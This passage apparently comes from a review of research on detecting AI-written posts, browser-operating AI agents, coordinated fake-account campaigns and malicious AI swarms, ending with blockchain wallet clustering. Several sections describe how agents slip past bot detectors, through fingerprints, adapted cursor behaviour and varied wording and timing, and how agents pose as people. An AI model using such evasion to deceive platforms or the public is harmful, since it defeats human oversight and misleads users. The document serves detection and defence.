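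Most of these accounts probably belonged to people. Yang and Menczer checked 100 of them by hand and judged that 76 were humans sharing something ChatGPT had written. Some of the others kept linking to the same three websites, whose domains were all registered on one of two days in February 2023. In all, 1,140 accounts linked to at least one of the sites. Yang and Menczer named this botnet fox8, after one of the sites.

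The accounts promoted cryptocurrency and posted selfies copied from other people's pages. Of their 1,205 self-revealing tweets, 81% were refusals to write harmful or hateful content, and 12% were replies to requests that the model couldn't fulfil, such as browsing Twitter. Harmless requests seldom trigger a refusal, so the 81% figure doesn't mean that most of the botnet's posts were hateful.

The accounts looked ordinary individually. They averaged 74 followers and about 150 tweets, and most were over seven years old. They mixed original tweets, replies and retweets much as a person might. Only comparing the accounts reveals that this mix was suspiciously similar from one to the next.

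With a threshold of 2.5, the middle of its scale, Botometer caught almost none of these accounts. Its developers had trained it before ChatGPT existed, on bots that behaved differently.

Yang and Menczer then tried two detectors of AI-written text. GPTZero, a commercial tool, gave probabilities near zero even to the tweets that identified their author as an AI language model. OpenAI's own detector scored those tweets very high, but its scores for the botnet's other tweets were spread across the whole 0–100 scale.

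Averaging OpenAI's scores over all of an account's tweets worked better. The bots averaged 57.7 and a comparison group of 1,140 people averaged 48.6. The best threshold, 52.7, gave an F1 of 0.84. The people's scores varied much more than the bots', with a standard deviation of 9.7 against 2.6. If both sets of scores were normally distributed, the threshold would catch about 97% of the bots and wrongly flag about a third of the people, which is consistent with the F1 of 0.84.

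Yang and Menczer tested OpenAI's detector on a random sample of Twitter accounts. Of the 1,986 accounts with at least one tweet it could process, it flagged 815, or 41%. They inspected the 250 with the highest scores and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many of the people wrongly flagged had only one or two very short tweets, since even "thank you" and "amen" scored above 60. OpenAI later withdrew the detector because it was unreliable.

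The fox8 accounts are also easier to find than most. The search would have missed accounts whose operator filtered out refusals, and models can now phrase refusals in many other ways. Yang and Menczer warned that outsiders might be unable to find the next such botnet, because Twitter had ended researchers' free access to its data.

### Training on imitations of real people

The detectors did poorly partly because nobody had trained them on the kind of text a social media bot writes. Trokhymovych and colleagues created such text by having language models impersonate real users. They collected 73,521 messages in 17 languages by 6,326 people from Reddit forums and public Telegram chats.

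For each person, a model read up to ten of their older conversations and wrote a short description of their interests and attitudes. In half the cases, the program also looked up the five older conversations most similar to the current one. A second model then wrote a reply where the real person had replied, at about the same length. The program replaced long dashes and curly quotation marks in the reply, unless the person used them too, so that a detector couldn't rely on punctuation. This produced 263,594 pairs of real and imitated messages.

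Trokhymovych and colleagues trained several detectors on these pairs, with no person appearing in both the training and test sets. They also tested the detectors on the fox8 accounts, which were not in any detector's training data. The table gives the AUC for two of their detectors, built on the older language models mBERT and RoBERTa, and for two existing detectors, Binoculars and OSM-Det. Binoculars needs no training on labelled examples, and OSM-Det was trained on other collections of AI-written text.

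| Detector | Imitations, one post | fox8, one post | fox8, whole account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| OSM-Det | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| mBERT, trained on imitations | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.99 |
| RoBERTa, trained on imitations | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.97 |

OSM-Det had an AUC of 0.999 on text like its training data, so a near-perfect score on familiar text is weak evidence of how well a detector works elsewhere. The detectors trained on imitations also did much worse on single fox8 posts, but they did well on whole accounts, where Trokhymovych and colleagues averaged the scores of all a user's posts.

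Averaging scores across an account's posts helps because weak evidence from each post adds up. With 20 posts per account, the mBERT detector reached an AUC of about 0.97. If every post were an independent clue of the same strength and the scores were normally distributed, 20 posts would give about 0.995. The measured figure is lower, presumably because some people consistently write like a language model, and scoring more of their posts doesn't correct the error.

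This is a large improvement on 2023, but the fox8 test is easy for two reasons. First, as Trokhymovych and colleagues acknowledge, its bots revealed that they were bots and used an early model. Second, the people in the comparison group wrote their tweets years before ChatGPT, so none of them could have used it to polish a post. The Reddit messages in the training data also date from 2018 or earlier, so the detectors mostly learned to separate AI-written text from text by people who had no AI help.

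Better imitations were also harder to detect. RoBERTa's AUC on single posts was 0.978 when the smaller of two models wrote the imitations and 0.961 when the larger one did. It fell from 0.986 to 0.953 when the imitating model was given similar conversations from the person it was imitating. These drops are small, but both imitating models are well behind today's best. Short posts are also harder to detect, with an AUC of 0.92 below 50 characters and 0.99 above 150.

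The imitations tested only writing, because a real person had already chosen each conversation and when to reply. An agent has to make these choices itself, and they might make it easier or harder to detect.

### Typing, scrolling and clicking

A platform can look for signs of automation in how an account's user operates its website. In *FP-Agent* (2026), Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria compared seven browsing agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome and the open-source Skyvern, with 56 students. Both groups booked a flight, shopped and replied in a forum on a website that recorded their actions.

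The agents were easy to tell from people. Some pasted text or filled in a field in one step. Those that typed left average gaps of about 1 to 10 milliseconds between keys, far shorter and more even than the students'. The students often pressed a key before releasing the previous one. The agents scrolled in jumps, and their pointers also jumped from one target to the next. ChatGPT Agent sometimes reported that it was running on a Mac while pasting with the Windows keyboard shortcut.

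Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise each of the seven agents and the students. The table shows its average F1 when it was trained on all three tasks and when one task was left out of training.

| Evidence | All tasks seen | Forum new | Flight booking new | Shopping new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing, scrolling and mouse | 0.999 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Browser properties | 0.82 | – | – | – |
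| Both | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The near-perfect scores were for tasks the classifier had already seen. On a new task, it was much less reliable when using behaviour alone, although in some of its errors it may have confused one agent with another rather than with a person. Adding browser properties recovered most of the loss, but this probably overstates how well the classifier detects agents. Each locally run agent used the same few computers throughout, while the students used their own, so the classifier could partly learn to recognise the researchers' machines.

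An agent's behaviour can also change. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) likewise found that most agents used the keyboard more than the mouse, but that Skyvern's mix of the two looked human. Wang and colleagues, however, saw no continuous mouse movement from Skyvern. A detector tuned to one version or set-up of an agent may therefore fail on another.

### When the agent adapts

Detectors built to separate people from older bots often miss AI agents. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) trained four such classifiers and tested them on 1,025 sessions in which Claude controlled a Chrome browser. Three classified between 30% and 39% of the sessions as human. The fourth detected them all, but it relied on signs such as missing scroll events, which are not specific to agents.

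When Choudhary and colleagues added agents to the training data as a separate category, their detectors caught every one. The detectors still caught 100% of the sessions when the team disguised the agent's cursor movements in increasingly realistic ways, ending with replays of real people's movements.

This result doesn't cover agents that control a browser in other ways, because the agent always used the same automation tool, Playwright. Playwright doesn't produce the raw stream of pointer and wheel events that a physical mouse does, and the detectors picked up its absence. Detection worked without using the pauses while the model was processing. The human sessions also came from a separate collection of people solving CAPTCHAs. Removing features that depended on the task didn't change how well agents were detected, but differences in how the two sets were recorded might still have helped.

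In *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?*, Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues (2026) tested defences with an agent outside those limits. It did far better, getting past the defences in 89% of cases on an independent benchmark, and released agent detectors accepted its behaviour as human. A detector's accuracy after agents adapt can therefore range from perfect to very poor, depending on whether the agent still leaves the trace that the detector learned.

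The remaining clue Nilforushan and colleagues found was the time between actions. The internet security company Akamai also reported gaps of two to three seconds between an agent's mouse actions, which it attributes to the model's thinking. Faster models will probably shorten these gaps. People also pause to read, so a detector would need a fairly long session to distinguish an agent's pauses from a person's.

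### Browser and network fingerprints

A fingerprint is the set of details that a browser or connection reveals, such as the screen size, installed fonts, processor and format of its requests. Older bots often left some of these blank or gave contradictory values. An agent running in an ordinary browser on its owner's laptop has the laptop's real fingerprint. In Wang and colleagues' tests, three different agents on the same Mac had identical fingerprints.

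Agents that run on a company's servers are easier to spot. Manus, for example, nearly always reported a Linux machine with no installed fonts. But a platform has to look for such details. When Wang and colleagues turned on Cloudflare's free bot protection for websites, it fully blocked only Manus, probably because Manus identifies itself.

Detection works better when it combines several layers of evidence. Fayolle (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, tested six web agents. Some got past every anti-bot tool in the study, but the combined evidence from their network connections, requests and browsers distinguished all six from people. Features meant to hide the agents often made them more conspicuous, because a partly altered fingerprint can be rarer than an ordinary one. Nilforushan and colleagues' results suggest that this holds for the disguises in current products,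 but not for every possible disguise.

Some agents don't use a browser. Cequence (2026), a security firm, describes agents that send requests directly to a company's servers, often from home internet addresses and with valid passwords. The page's code never runs, so it can't record cursor movements or a fingerprint. The platform can then examine only the requests, including their order and frequency.

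### Bots posing as agents, and agents posing as people

By late 2026, websites faced both of the problems named in *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026), which reports two cases from Cequence, a company that sells protection against bots. In one week in October, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a popular consumer AI agent. They all went to the sign-in page, where attackers were testing stolen passwords, and all failed. That was about one and a half times as many visits as Cequence counted that week from all genuine agents across five industries.

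Cequence's *AI Agent Impersonation* also describes this tactic, used by a single actor who posed as 32 different AI bots while looking for passwords and other credentials.

The other case in Pogorelec's article involved a real agent that looked like a person. In September, the day after a large consumer platform launched a personal agent, new traffic appeared on a telecom company's website. Within three weeks, it grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The agent signed in, passed security checks, read bills and put devices in shopping carts, while presenting itself as an ordinary desktop browser.

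A company detected an agent's traffic by how quickly it adopted a new browser version. The company's customers took about two weeks to switch, but the share of the agent's traffic using the new version rose from almost none to about 98% in 48 hours. This happened because one operator was updating a fleet of browsers, which no single session would have shown. The company let the traffic continue under monitoring because the agent was doing ordinary customer tasks.

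Both cases rest on one vendor's data, but they show why a name or a browser label is weak evidence. A verified disclosure of identity would be stronger, but Lagonsin (2026), in *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says*, reports that 97.7% of legitimate agent sessions seen by another vendor, Arkose Labs, didn't include one. A platform therefore can't treat its absence as a sign of fraud.

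Some sites may want to admit agents while keeping out simple bots. *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) compared how people, bots and agents used a website, and its four classifiers averaged 95.8% accuracy. The result is promising but preliminary, because the study had only twelve human participants.

### People who look like software

Several groups of real people are likely to trigger these detectors. For example, a baker who writes a week's posts on Sunday and schedules them for eight each morning produces the same regular gaps as a bot on a timer, so a classifier that relied on timing alone would flag the baker's account.

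A more serious problem is that a detector trained on the signals above could flag people who use assistive technology as agents. Someone who can't use a mouse may move through a page with the keyboard, and dictation software can insert a whole sentence at once. Wang and colleagues' human participants were all undergraduates, and Choudhary and colleagues' participants solved visual puzzles with a mouse. Neither study reports how often its detector would flag people who use assistive tools, so a platform should measure this before it blocks anyone.

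Brief visits cause mistakes too. Akamai found that the people its model misclassified as agents had usually opened a page, clicked one link and left. Their sessions contained too little movement to distinguish them from agents.

Text detectors risk mistaking people who write in a second language for machines. Detectors such as Binoculars look for text that a language model could easily have predicted, and language learners tend to use common words and simple sentences. Trokhymovych and colleagues don't report results separately for native and non-native writers, but they do report them by language. RoBERTa's AUC on single posts was 0.978 in English and only 0.733 in Chinese, so the same detector would treat people who post in Chinese much less fairly.

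### Machine-written text and agent-run accounts

People who write with AI help are probably the largest group, and a text detector can correctly flag their posts as AI-written but misclassify their accounts as automated. Someone may ask a model to translate a post, fix its grammar or write the whole thing, but they still run the account, read the result and decide to publish it. Yang and Menczer's sample included 76 such cases in 100, all containing the phrase that exposed fox8.

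Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would have poor precision as a detector of agents, because people post AI-written text too. Suppose agents run 20,000 of a platform's 1,000,000 accounts, and another 150,000 belong to people who regularly post AI-written text. The detector would flag all 170,000, but only about 12% of them would be agent-run.

Text detectors also miss agents that repost other people's words or upload text that a person wrote. More than a third of the fox8 accounts' activity consisted of retweets and quotes.

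Device evidence can help distinguish a person using an AI assistant from an AI agent. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) recommends that researchers who run online surveys record keystrokes, mouse movements and switches between windows. Window switches can help identify real participants who get part of their answers from a chatbot. On a social network, AI-written text with human typing and mouse movements would suggest a person with an assistant, while the same text with mechanical clicks would suggest an agent. Platforms can make this comparison, but outsiders can't because they see only the text. It works only if the agent hasn't learned to imitate human input.

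Automated clicks don't show whether a person or an agent decides what an account does. A person might dictate a post and ask an agent to publish it, or give an agent a goal and leave it alone for a month. The device could record much the same behaviour in both cases, and the person behind either account would pass a liveness check.

Trokhymovych and colleagues say that platforms shouldn't use their detectors to ban accounts automatically, and that a person should review any punishment. This is sensible, but a reviewer who has only the account's posts will often have to guess. Yang and Menczer found that even experts had trouble judging fox8 accounts one at a time. The platform should therefore also give the account's owner a chance to explain.

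## Finding a common operator behind coordinated accounts

Only a comparison of the fox8 accounts showed that they were suspiciously alike. Coordination detection makes such comparisons systematically. It doesn't need a friendship graph, so it can work against operators like those on Renren, whose Sybils mostly had no links to one another.

### Building a graph from shared behaviour

Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, described a general way to do this without any labelled examples. They build a graph in which an edge means that two accounts behaved alike. The behaviour can be anything the researcher has a record of, such as links, hashtags or posting times. The method has four steps:

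1. Record what each account did, to what, and when.
2. Score each pair of accounts by how much of their activity matches.
3. Discard pairs whose similarity could be due to chance or a shared interest.
4. Group the accounts that are still connected.

A common score is the Jaccard similarity. If two actions match when they concern the same object and happen within a set time of each other, then for accounts A and B

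J(A, B) = matched actions ÷ (A's actions + B's actions − matched actions).

The score is 0 if nothing matches and 1 if everything does.

Suppose Rosa and Theo are two of the 10,000 accounts on a gardening forum. In one week Rosa shares eight links and Theo shares six. They have five links in common:

| Link | Rosa | Theo | Accounts that shared it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm warning | Mon 08:02 | Mon 08:09 | 2,000 |
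| Seed shop's blog | Tue 14:10 | Tue 14:13 | 5 |
| Pruning video | Wed 09:00 | Wed 17:00 | 40 |
| Petition against a reservoir | Thu 21:40 | Thu 21:46 | 5 |
| Council candidate's page | Sat 11:05 | Sat 11:07 | 5 |

With a ten-minute window, every link except the pruning video matches, so the score is 4 ÷ (8 + 6 − 4) = 0.4. The formula gives the storm warning as much weight as the petition, although a fifth of the forum shared the warning. Leaving the warning out lowers the score to 3 ÷ (7 + 5 − 3) = 0.33, but the remaining matches are much better evidence. Some systems get a similar effect by giving rare objects more weight.

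The three rare links are very unlikely to be a coincidence. Suppose 1,000 links that week were each shared by exactly five accounts. If people picked links at random, about one pair of accounts on the forum would have two of these links in common, and the odds against even one pair having three would be about 15,000 to 1. Rosa and Theo also posted each of the three links within minutes of each other.

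But people don't pick links at random. If Rosa and Theo both subscribe to a newsletter that included all three links, they might well share them soon after each issue arrives. They should then be compared with other subscribers rather than the average forum member. This makes the third step the hardest, because someone has to decide how similar independent accounts of the same kind would be.

### SynchroTrap at Facebook

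Facebook used this approach on a very large scale in 2013, in a system called SynchroTrap. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes the system. Cao had earlier led the work on SybilRank.

Facebook had more than 600 million daily users, too many to compare every pair. SynchroTrap therefore compared two accounts only if they had acted on the same target, such as a page or an Instagram profile, or had used the same internet address. Cao and colleagues chose these criteria because operators face constraints that push their accounts to act together. An operator has a limited number of machines and addresses, and customers who buy likes want a certain number on a particular page by a certain date.

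SynchroTrap calculated the Jaccard similarity for each pair of accounts over a period such as a week. It linked pairs whose similarity was above a threshold and treated every connected group as a cluster. A single strong match is enough to join a cluster, so someone who happens to resemble one member can be included. Facebook reduced this risk by ignoring small clusters, after its security team found that nearly all the accounts in clusters of more than 200 were malicious. The company also cancelled an account's actions only if they matched those of every other account in the cluster.

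In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns involving more than two million accounts. The largest group, 531 campaigns, sold followers on Instagram. Facebook's security staff inspected random samples from each of the five areas where SynchroTrap ran and confirmed at least 99% of the accounts in each as malicious. In the three areas where Facebook had other detection tools for comparison, it had not found between 76% and 98% of the accounts with those tools.

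Nobody measured recall, and the size limit means that an operator with 150 personas could have escaped. A cluster also doesn't prove that its accounts are fake, because one operator can control accounts whose real owners need help more than a ban. Among the accounts that staff reviewed for promoting rogue apps, 29% were fake, but 43% belonged to people with malware on their computers and 21% to people whom the operator had tricked.

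Cao and colleagues expected operators to respond by spreading their accounts' actions over more time, addresses or targets. They proved an upper limit on how many accounts could act on one target without detection. However, with their example values of one-hour matching windows over a week, the limit is more than 10⁴⁹ accounts, which is too high to give any practical protection. The true number must be far smaller, because the proof ignores most of the effect of the similarity threshold. A better argument for the method is that a slower campaign earns less and ties up more resources. This strongly deters someone who has to deliver paid likes within days, but does little to deter someone trying to change opinion over a year.

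### What varied wording and timing remove

Language models can easily give each account its own wording, and an agent can just as easily post on its own schedule. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) measured how this affects detection. They collected real messages about the wars in Gaza and Iran from up to 195 public Telegram channels. They then added campaigns by 5, 10 or 20 invented channels to the data, without posting anything to Telegram, so they knew exactly which channels were coordinated.

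Each invented channel imitated the style of a real one and published ten ordinary posts a day as cover. In most of the campaigns, it also published four posts a day promoting a fictional story, such as one about an invented relief group diverting aid. The table shows how well five kinds of comparison performed, first against a campaign that suited them and then after one change. Ranges are AUCs.

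| What the detector compares | Campaign that suits it | Result | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | All channels post the same words | Perfect | Each channel rewords the story | 0.36–0.53 |
| Links | Posts carry the same link | Perfect | No links | Uninformative |
| Posting times | Channels post within five minutes | 0.95–0.97 | Posts spread over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
| Shared words and phrases | Reworded story with invented names | 0.86–0.93 | Vague story without names | 0.74–0.80 |
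| Meaning | Four campaign posts a day | 1.00 | One vague post a day | 0.87–0.94 |

The first three detectors became useless after changes that were easy for the operator to make. Comparing the meaning of posts remained much more effective. A model converts each post into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings get similar lists even if one is in Russian and the other in English. Rewording, translation and staggered timing did not affect this method as long as the campaign posted four times a day.

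The slower campaigns were hard to detect, despite AUCs of 0.87 to 0.94. An AUC of 0.94 means that about 6% of the real channels rank above a typical campaign channel. With 195 real channels, that is about twelve, enough to fill the top ten. In the test, an analyst who checked the ten highest-ranked channels would have found one campaign channel on average. When each channel also restated the story in its own persona's voice, the average fell to about one in every thirty channels checked. To catch eight of the ten persona channels, the detector would also have to flag about 32 of the real ones.

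The campaigns may have been easier to find because they used channels that broadcast to subscribers rather than personal accounts, and because the cover posts all drew on the same day's headlines. Agents with separate hobbies and circles of friends would have less in common.

### The argument about swarms

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warned about this kind of operation in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in January 2026. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with lasting identities and memories that work towards shared objectives while varying their tone and content. The agents adapt to people's reactions, need very little human oversight and can operate on several platforms at once.

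They argue that existing detection methods look for suspicious similarity between accounts, which agents with realistic photographs, local slang and different posting rhythms don't produce. One operator could run thousands of personas that occasionally synchronise their goals and otherwise adapt to their own surroundings, so there might be no regular orders to detect either.

Schroeder and colleagues nevertheless want platforms to scan live traffic continuously for statistically unlikely coordination, with public audits of the results. Platforms would judge whether accounts are independent, so no one would have to decide whether their posts are true. They also suggest running simulated swarms on artificial networks to find what the detectors miss. They expect operators to respond by training swarms to imitate real grassroots movements, so they aim to make manipulation more expensive and more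 likely to be discovered, not to prevent it altogether.

The article argues that swarms defeat similarity tests, but it also proposes looking for unlikely coordination. These positions are compatible only if detectors can use something that the swarm can't vary, and the article doesn't specify a statistic that would do this. The best candidate is the shared objective in the article's own definition of a swarm, because the agents eventually have to act on it. Antonakaki and Ioannidis's results support this for loud campaigns.

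A swarm can make even its shared objective hard to use as evidence by rarely posting about it. Suppose 1,000 personas each write 100 posts a month and mention the reservoir in only one of them. If the subject normally gets 50 posts a month, the platform will notice the extra 1,000. It still can't tell which of the accounts that have started posting about the reservoir are fake, because 99% of each persona's posts are about something else.

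It is also unclear how many such swarms exist. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a study of the risks for African countries, says that the components are emerging but that nobody has yet shown that fully autonomous, self-reinforcing swarms are widely used. It distinguishes these swarms from ordinary botnets and from campaigns in which people make the decisions and use AI to write the posts. The distinction matters for detection because human staff leave traces of their own.

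### What an operator may still leave behind

People paid to run fake accounts tend to cut corners. In *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world*, Schoch, Keller and colleagues (2022) argue that campaigns leave detectable patterns partly because organisers and their paid workers have different interests. Russia's Internet Research Agency, for example, ran accounts on both sides of American politics around the 2016 election. GESIS's *It's not easy to spot disinformation on Twitter* reports that the agency's supposed Black Lives Matter activists and its right-wing accounts posted 1,661 identical tweets. Some staff found common ground between the two roles in a debate about the Oscars, and copied and pasted similar messages in both.

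An AI agent has no shift to finish early, so this sort of evidence should become rarer. Other traces are harder to remove, though each has an innocent explanation too:

| What the accounts have in common | How it could link them | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Targets or goals | They all attack the same candidate or praise the same product | Many people hold that opinion |
| Model habits | They use the same odd phrases or make the same mistakes | Their owners use the same AI model |
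| Hosting | They connect from the same servers | Their owners use the same agent service |
| Creation records | Someone opened them in one batch | A news event brought in many new users |
| Payment | One customer pays for their phone numbers or model use | A company manages accounts for several clients |

Outsiders can see the first two, but only platforms and service providers can see most of the rest. Creation records helped link fox8's websites, but an operator who buys old accounts from several sellers gets accounts with unrelated creation dates. Payment records can be very strong evidence. On blockchains, where payments are public, they are the basis of wallet clustering.

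*Propaganda Forensics* (2026) tries to reconstruct how an AI-driven campaign produced its texts from repeated passages, signs of which model it used, and instructions that leaked into the published articles. A leaked instruction is much better evidence of a common operator than a phrase the model often uses, because few of the thousands of people using the same model write the same prompt.

Claims about hosting also need checking. In 2026, viral posts claimed that strikes on data centres belonging to Yandex, a Russian technology company, had silenced Russian bots. Many political accounts going quiet at once would have been good evidence that they depended on the same servers, but Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* examined claims involving the AfD, MAGA and Reform UK and found no notable decline in activity.

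### Finding short campaigns in a stream of posts

A platform can look for moments when unusually many AI-written posts appear on one subject, instead of comparing accounts in pairs. Researchers turned to this method after similarity tests began to fail. *Artificial Social Media Campaign Creation for Benchmarking and Challenging Detection Approaches* showed that even GPT-Neo, an early, fairly weak language model, could produce campaigns that evaded detectors based on grouping similar posts. *Lost in Transformation* then found that classifiers that were unreliable on single messages could still reveal a campaign if it released a large amount of artificial text at once.

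Timing matters because a burst of AI-written posts is easier to detect than the same posts spread out. Suppose a classifier catches 70% of AI-written posts and wrongly flags 10% of human ones. In an hour with 1,000 human posts about an election, it flags about 100, give or take 10. If a campaign adds 100 AI-written posts in that hour, the count rises to about 170, well outside normal variation. If the campaign spreads the same posts over 100 hours, it adds less than one flag an hour, which is too few to distinguish from normal variation.

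Grimme tested a more elaborate version in November 2026. He used GPT to write messages and inserted them into real streams of posts as small campaigns. He then tried several classifiers, and RoBERTa did best. Adding up its scores by time, user and topic revealed clear patterns from the artificial campaigns. In this test Grimme had ground truth because he had inserted the campaigns himself.

He then applied the method to posts about the 2024 US presidential election and found that AI-generated content and coordinated activity were increasing. Nobody knows which of those posts belonged to a campaign, so this part of the study can't confirm that the method found real operators. More people were also using chatbots to write their posts in 2024, and a classifier of AI-written text would flag those posts too.

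### Agents that coordinate without orders

*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) studied how much instruction agents need to act as a team. It simulated an X-like network of 50 agents. Forty played ordinary users, half of them sympathetic to a political candidate and half opposed. The other ten had to promote the candidate and spread a hashtag that only they knew at first.

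The ten campaign agents worked under three conditions. In the first, each knew only the goal. In the second, each also knew who its teammates were. In the third, they also met every five rounds to review their results and propose tactics, and another agent ranked the proposals. No person directed them in any condition.

When the agents knew more, they followed and answered one another more, wrote more similar posts, and reshared more of the same content. Agents that only learned their teammates' names coordinated nearly as much as those that held meetings. An operator may therefore not need to send orders, and investigators who look for a command centre may find nothing.

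This also helps defenders, because a behaviour graph records mutual follows and shared reposts. An operator could keep the agents from knowing about one another, but they would then support each other less. Each agent's role in this experiment is known, but Orlando and colleagues measured how strongly the agents coordinated and did not measure how well a detector could identify them. Campaign agents also made up a fifth of the population, far more than any real operator could expect on a large platform.

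### Coordination on Moltbook

Moltbook, the discussion site for AI agents, lets researchers study agents that nobody placed there for an experiment. *MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) covers 30 days of activity on the site from late January 2026, including 11,874 agents, 57,465 posts and 101,500 comments. It counts a coordination episode whenever at least five agents commented on or upvoted the same post or comment within ten minutes.

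The researchers found 5,479 episodes around posts. The episodes lasted about four minutes on average and involved about nine agents. Posts with an episode got roughly six times as many comments and upvotes in their first five days as similar posts without one. These posts also appeared more than three times as often in the researchers' saved snapshots of Moltbook's feeds.

These differences don't show that coordination made the posts popular. An episode consists of comments and upvotes, so a post with an episode has at least five of them by definition. Popular posts also produce episodes without coordination. If 30 unconnected agents comment on a post in an hour, that averages five every ten minutes. Mukherjee and colleagues describe the figures as associations, not effects, but that wording understates the problem of overlap between the two measures. At least one of their other figures can't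 be right under their stated definition, which requires at least five agents per episode. They report an average of 4.15 agents for the 13 episodes around comments.

MoltGraph has no ground truth about coordination. Its labels combine bursts of activity with Moltbook's own spam flags, and Mukherjee and colleagues say that false positives and false negatives are both likely. They didn't train a detector on the data, but it is public, so others can use it to test one, preferably by training on earlier weeks and testing on later ones. A random split would let the detector memorise the busiest agents.

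Ownership records can be misleading, even though they look like hard evidence. One X account, belonging to Moltbook's creator, is linked to 2,328 Moltbook agents, while the next largest is linked to four. Mukherjee and colleagues explain that many of the creator's agents exist to maintain and test the site. Excluding this activity removed more than half of the coordinated posts. However, the ten agents whose posts attracted the most discussion are all linked to the same account, which is odd for maintenance accounts. Faulty ownership data might partly explain this.

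### Fans, activists and agents built on the same model

People who each run their own account can also coordinate their posts. A singer's fans may agree to post a hashtag at eight o'clock on the day an album comes out, and campaigners against a new road may all paste the same letter into the council's comment page. Both groups would score very highly on measures of identical text and timing, even though each person means what they post. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that real grassroots activity often comes in bursts and is hard to tell from a swarm.

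These mistakes affect some groups of channels more than others. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis set their meaning-based detector to catch 80% of the slow persona campaign, it wrongly flagged 30% of the channels focused on alternative geopolitics and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but only 2% of the Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. During the war between Iran and Israel in June 2025, however, the detector that compared words flagged five of the eight Israeli channels. That sample is too small to give a reliable rate, but channels that relay the same news agencies risk looking like a campaign.

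Independent AI agents make the confusion worse. If a thousand people each ask an assistant built on the same model to comment on the morning's news, many of the comments will make the same points in a similar style. The agents may also influence one another. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) cites research suggesting that groups of interacting agents can spontaneously develop shared conventions and biases.

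Antonakaki and Ioannidis replaced 100 of the real channels with agents that all ran on one model and imitated those channels' earlier posts. The agents weren't part of any campaign, but the typical agent's similarity score was about 40 times that of a typical real channel. When campaign channels were added to this simulated network, the meaning-based detector's AUC fell to between 0.57 and 0.61, even for the kind of campaign it had detected perfectly among real channels. Some of the fall is due to the campaign channels' heavier cover traffic, about 45 posts a day instead of ten, but the agents' similarity to one another seems to be the main reason.

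When ordinary agents could see the campaign's posts, 10 to 15 of them repeated its story in their own words, and the detector flagged many of these agents as campaign members. On a real platform, the same error would punish people for believing a lie.

A platform therefore needs to know how similar agents with different operators are before it treats similarity as evidence. Suppose 90% of account pairs with a common operator exceed some similarity threshold, while only 0.1% of pairs of unrelated people do. A score above the threshold then multiplies the odds of a common operator by 900. But if both accounts are agents on the same model, and 30% of unrelated pairs of such agents also exceed the threshold, the odds only triple.

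Platforms can also respond in ways that allow for doubt. Mukherjee and colleagues recommend treating coordination as a warning sign and having a person review the evidence. Facebook gave most of SynchroTrap's suspects a further test, such as a CAPTCHA. However, between 5% and 15% of the accounts SynchroTrap caught reappeared, some because they had passed the test. Schroeder and colleagues suggest giving artificial engagement less weight when ranking posts. If a platform suspects that 1,000 accounts have one operator, it could count their upvotes as a single vote while it investigates. This would harm a real fan club far less than suspending all its members.

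## Grouping wallets that belong to one owner on blockchains

Wallet clustering is a method of looking for wallets with the same owner by analyzing their payments on a blockchain. A blockchain is a shared ledger where anyone can see which account paid which, how much and when.

A blockchain account, or wallet, consists of a public address and a secret key that controls it. Software can create one in a moment, for free and without the owner's name. Sending a transaction from a wallet usually requires a fee in the blockchain's own currency, which is ether (ETH) on Ethereum. A new wallet is empty, so somebody has to send it ether first, and that payment stays on the public record.

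### Why one person opens thousands of wallets

Many blockchain projects hold airdrops, which are free grants of new tokens to people who have used the project. Recipients can usually sell the tokens and can often use them to vote on how the project is run. A project that doesn't check identities can only count wallets, so someone with many wallets can collect many grants, a practice called airdrop farming.

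Arbitrum, a network that handles Ethereum transactions more cheaply, held one of the best-known airdrops in March 2023. Under the rules in the Arbitrum Foundation's *$ARB airdrop eligibility and distribution specifications*, a wallet needed at least three points, which it could earn by moving money onto the network, being active in two different months, and making more than four transactions. A wallet that did this late in the qualifying period got 625 tokens, and no wallet could get more than 10,250. So 1,000 such wallets could collect 625,000 tokens, about 61 times the maximum for a single wallet.

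### What a payment link shows

Payments between wallets also form a graph, but a wallet's owner can't refuse a payment the way a person can refuse a friend request. Anyone can create a link to a stranger's wallet by sending it a few cents, so random-walk ranking would work badly on a payment graph.

Clustering relies on people often moving money between their own wallets. A single payment is only weak evidence of common ownership, since people also pay shops, lend to friends and give presents. The first payment into a wallet is better evidence, because whoever opens a hundred wallets has to fund all of them. In *Fighting Sybils in Airdrops*, Liu and Zhu (2022) looked for wallets that received tokens from the same source and then used the same applications in similar ways. Most later methods use the same two kinds of evidence.

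### From the first payment to a cluster

The project page for Arbitrum's screening, *sybil detection*, sets out a fairly typical procedure:

1. Remove addresses that serve many people, such as those of exchanges, smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain) and bridges, which move money between blockchains.
2. Draw one graph of all the remaining payments. Draw a second graph that keeps only the first ether payment into each wallet, its funding, and the last one out, its sweep.
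3. Split each graph into groups of connected wallets.
4. Break up the large groups with the Louvain algorithm, which looks for sets of wallets with more payments among themselves than chance would produce.
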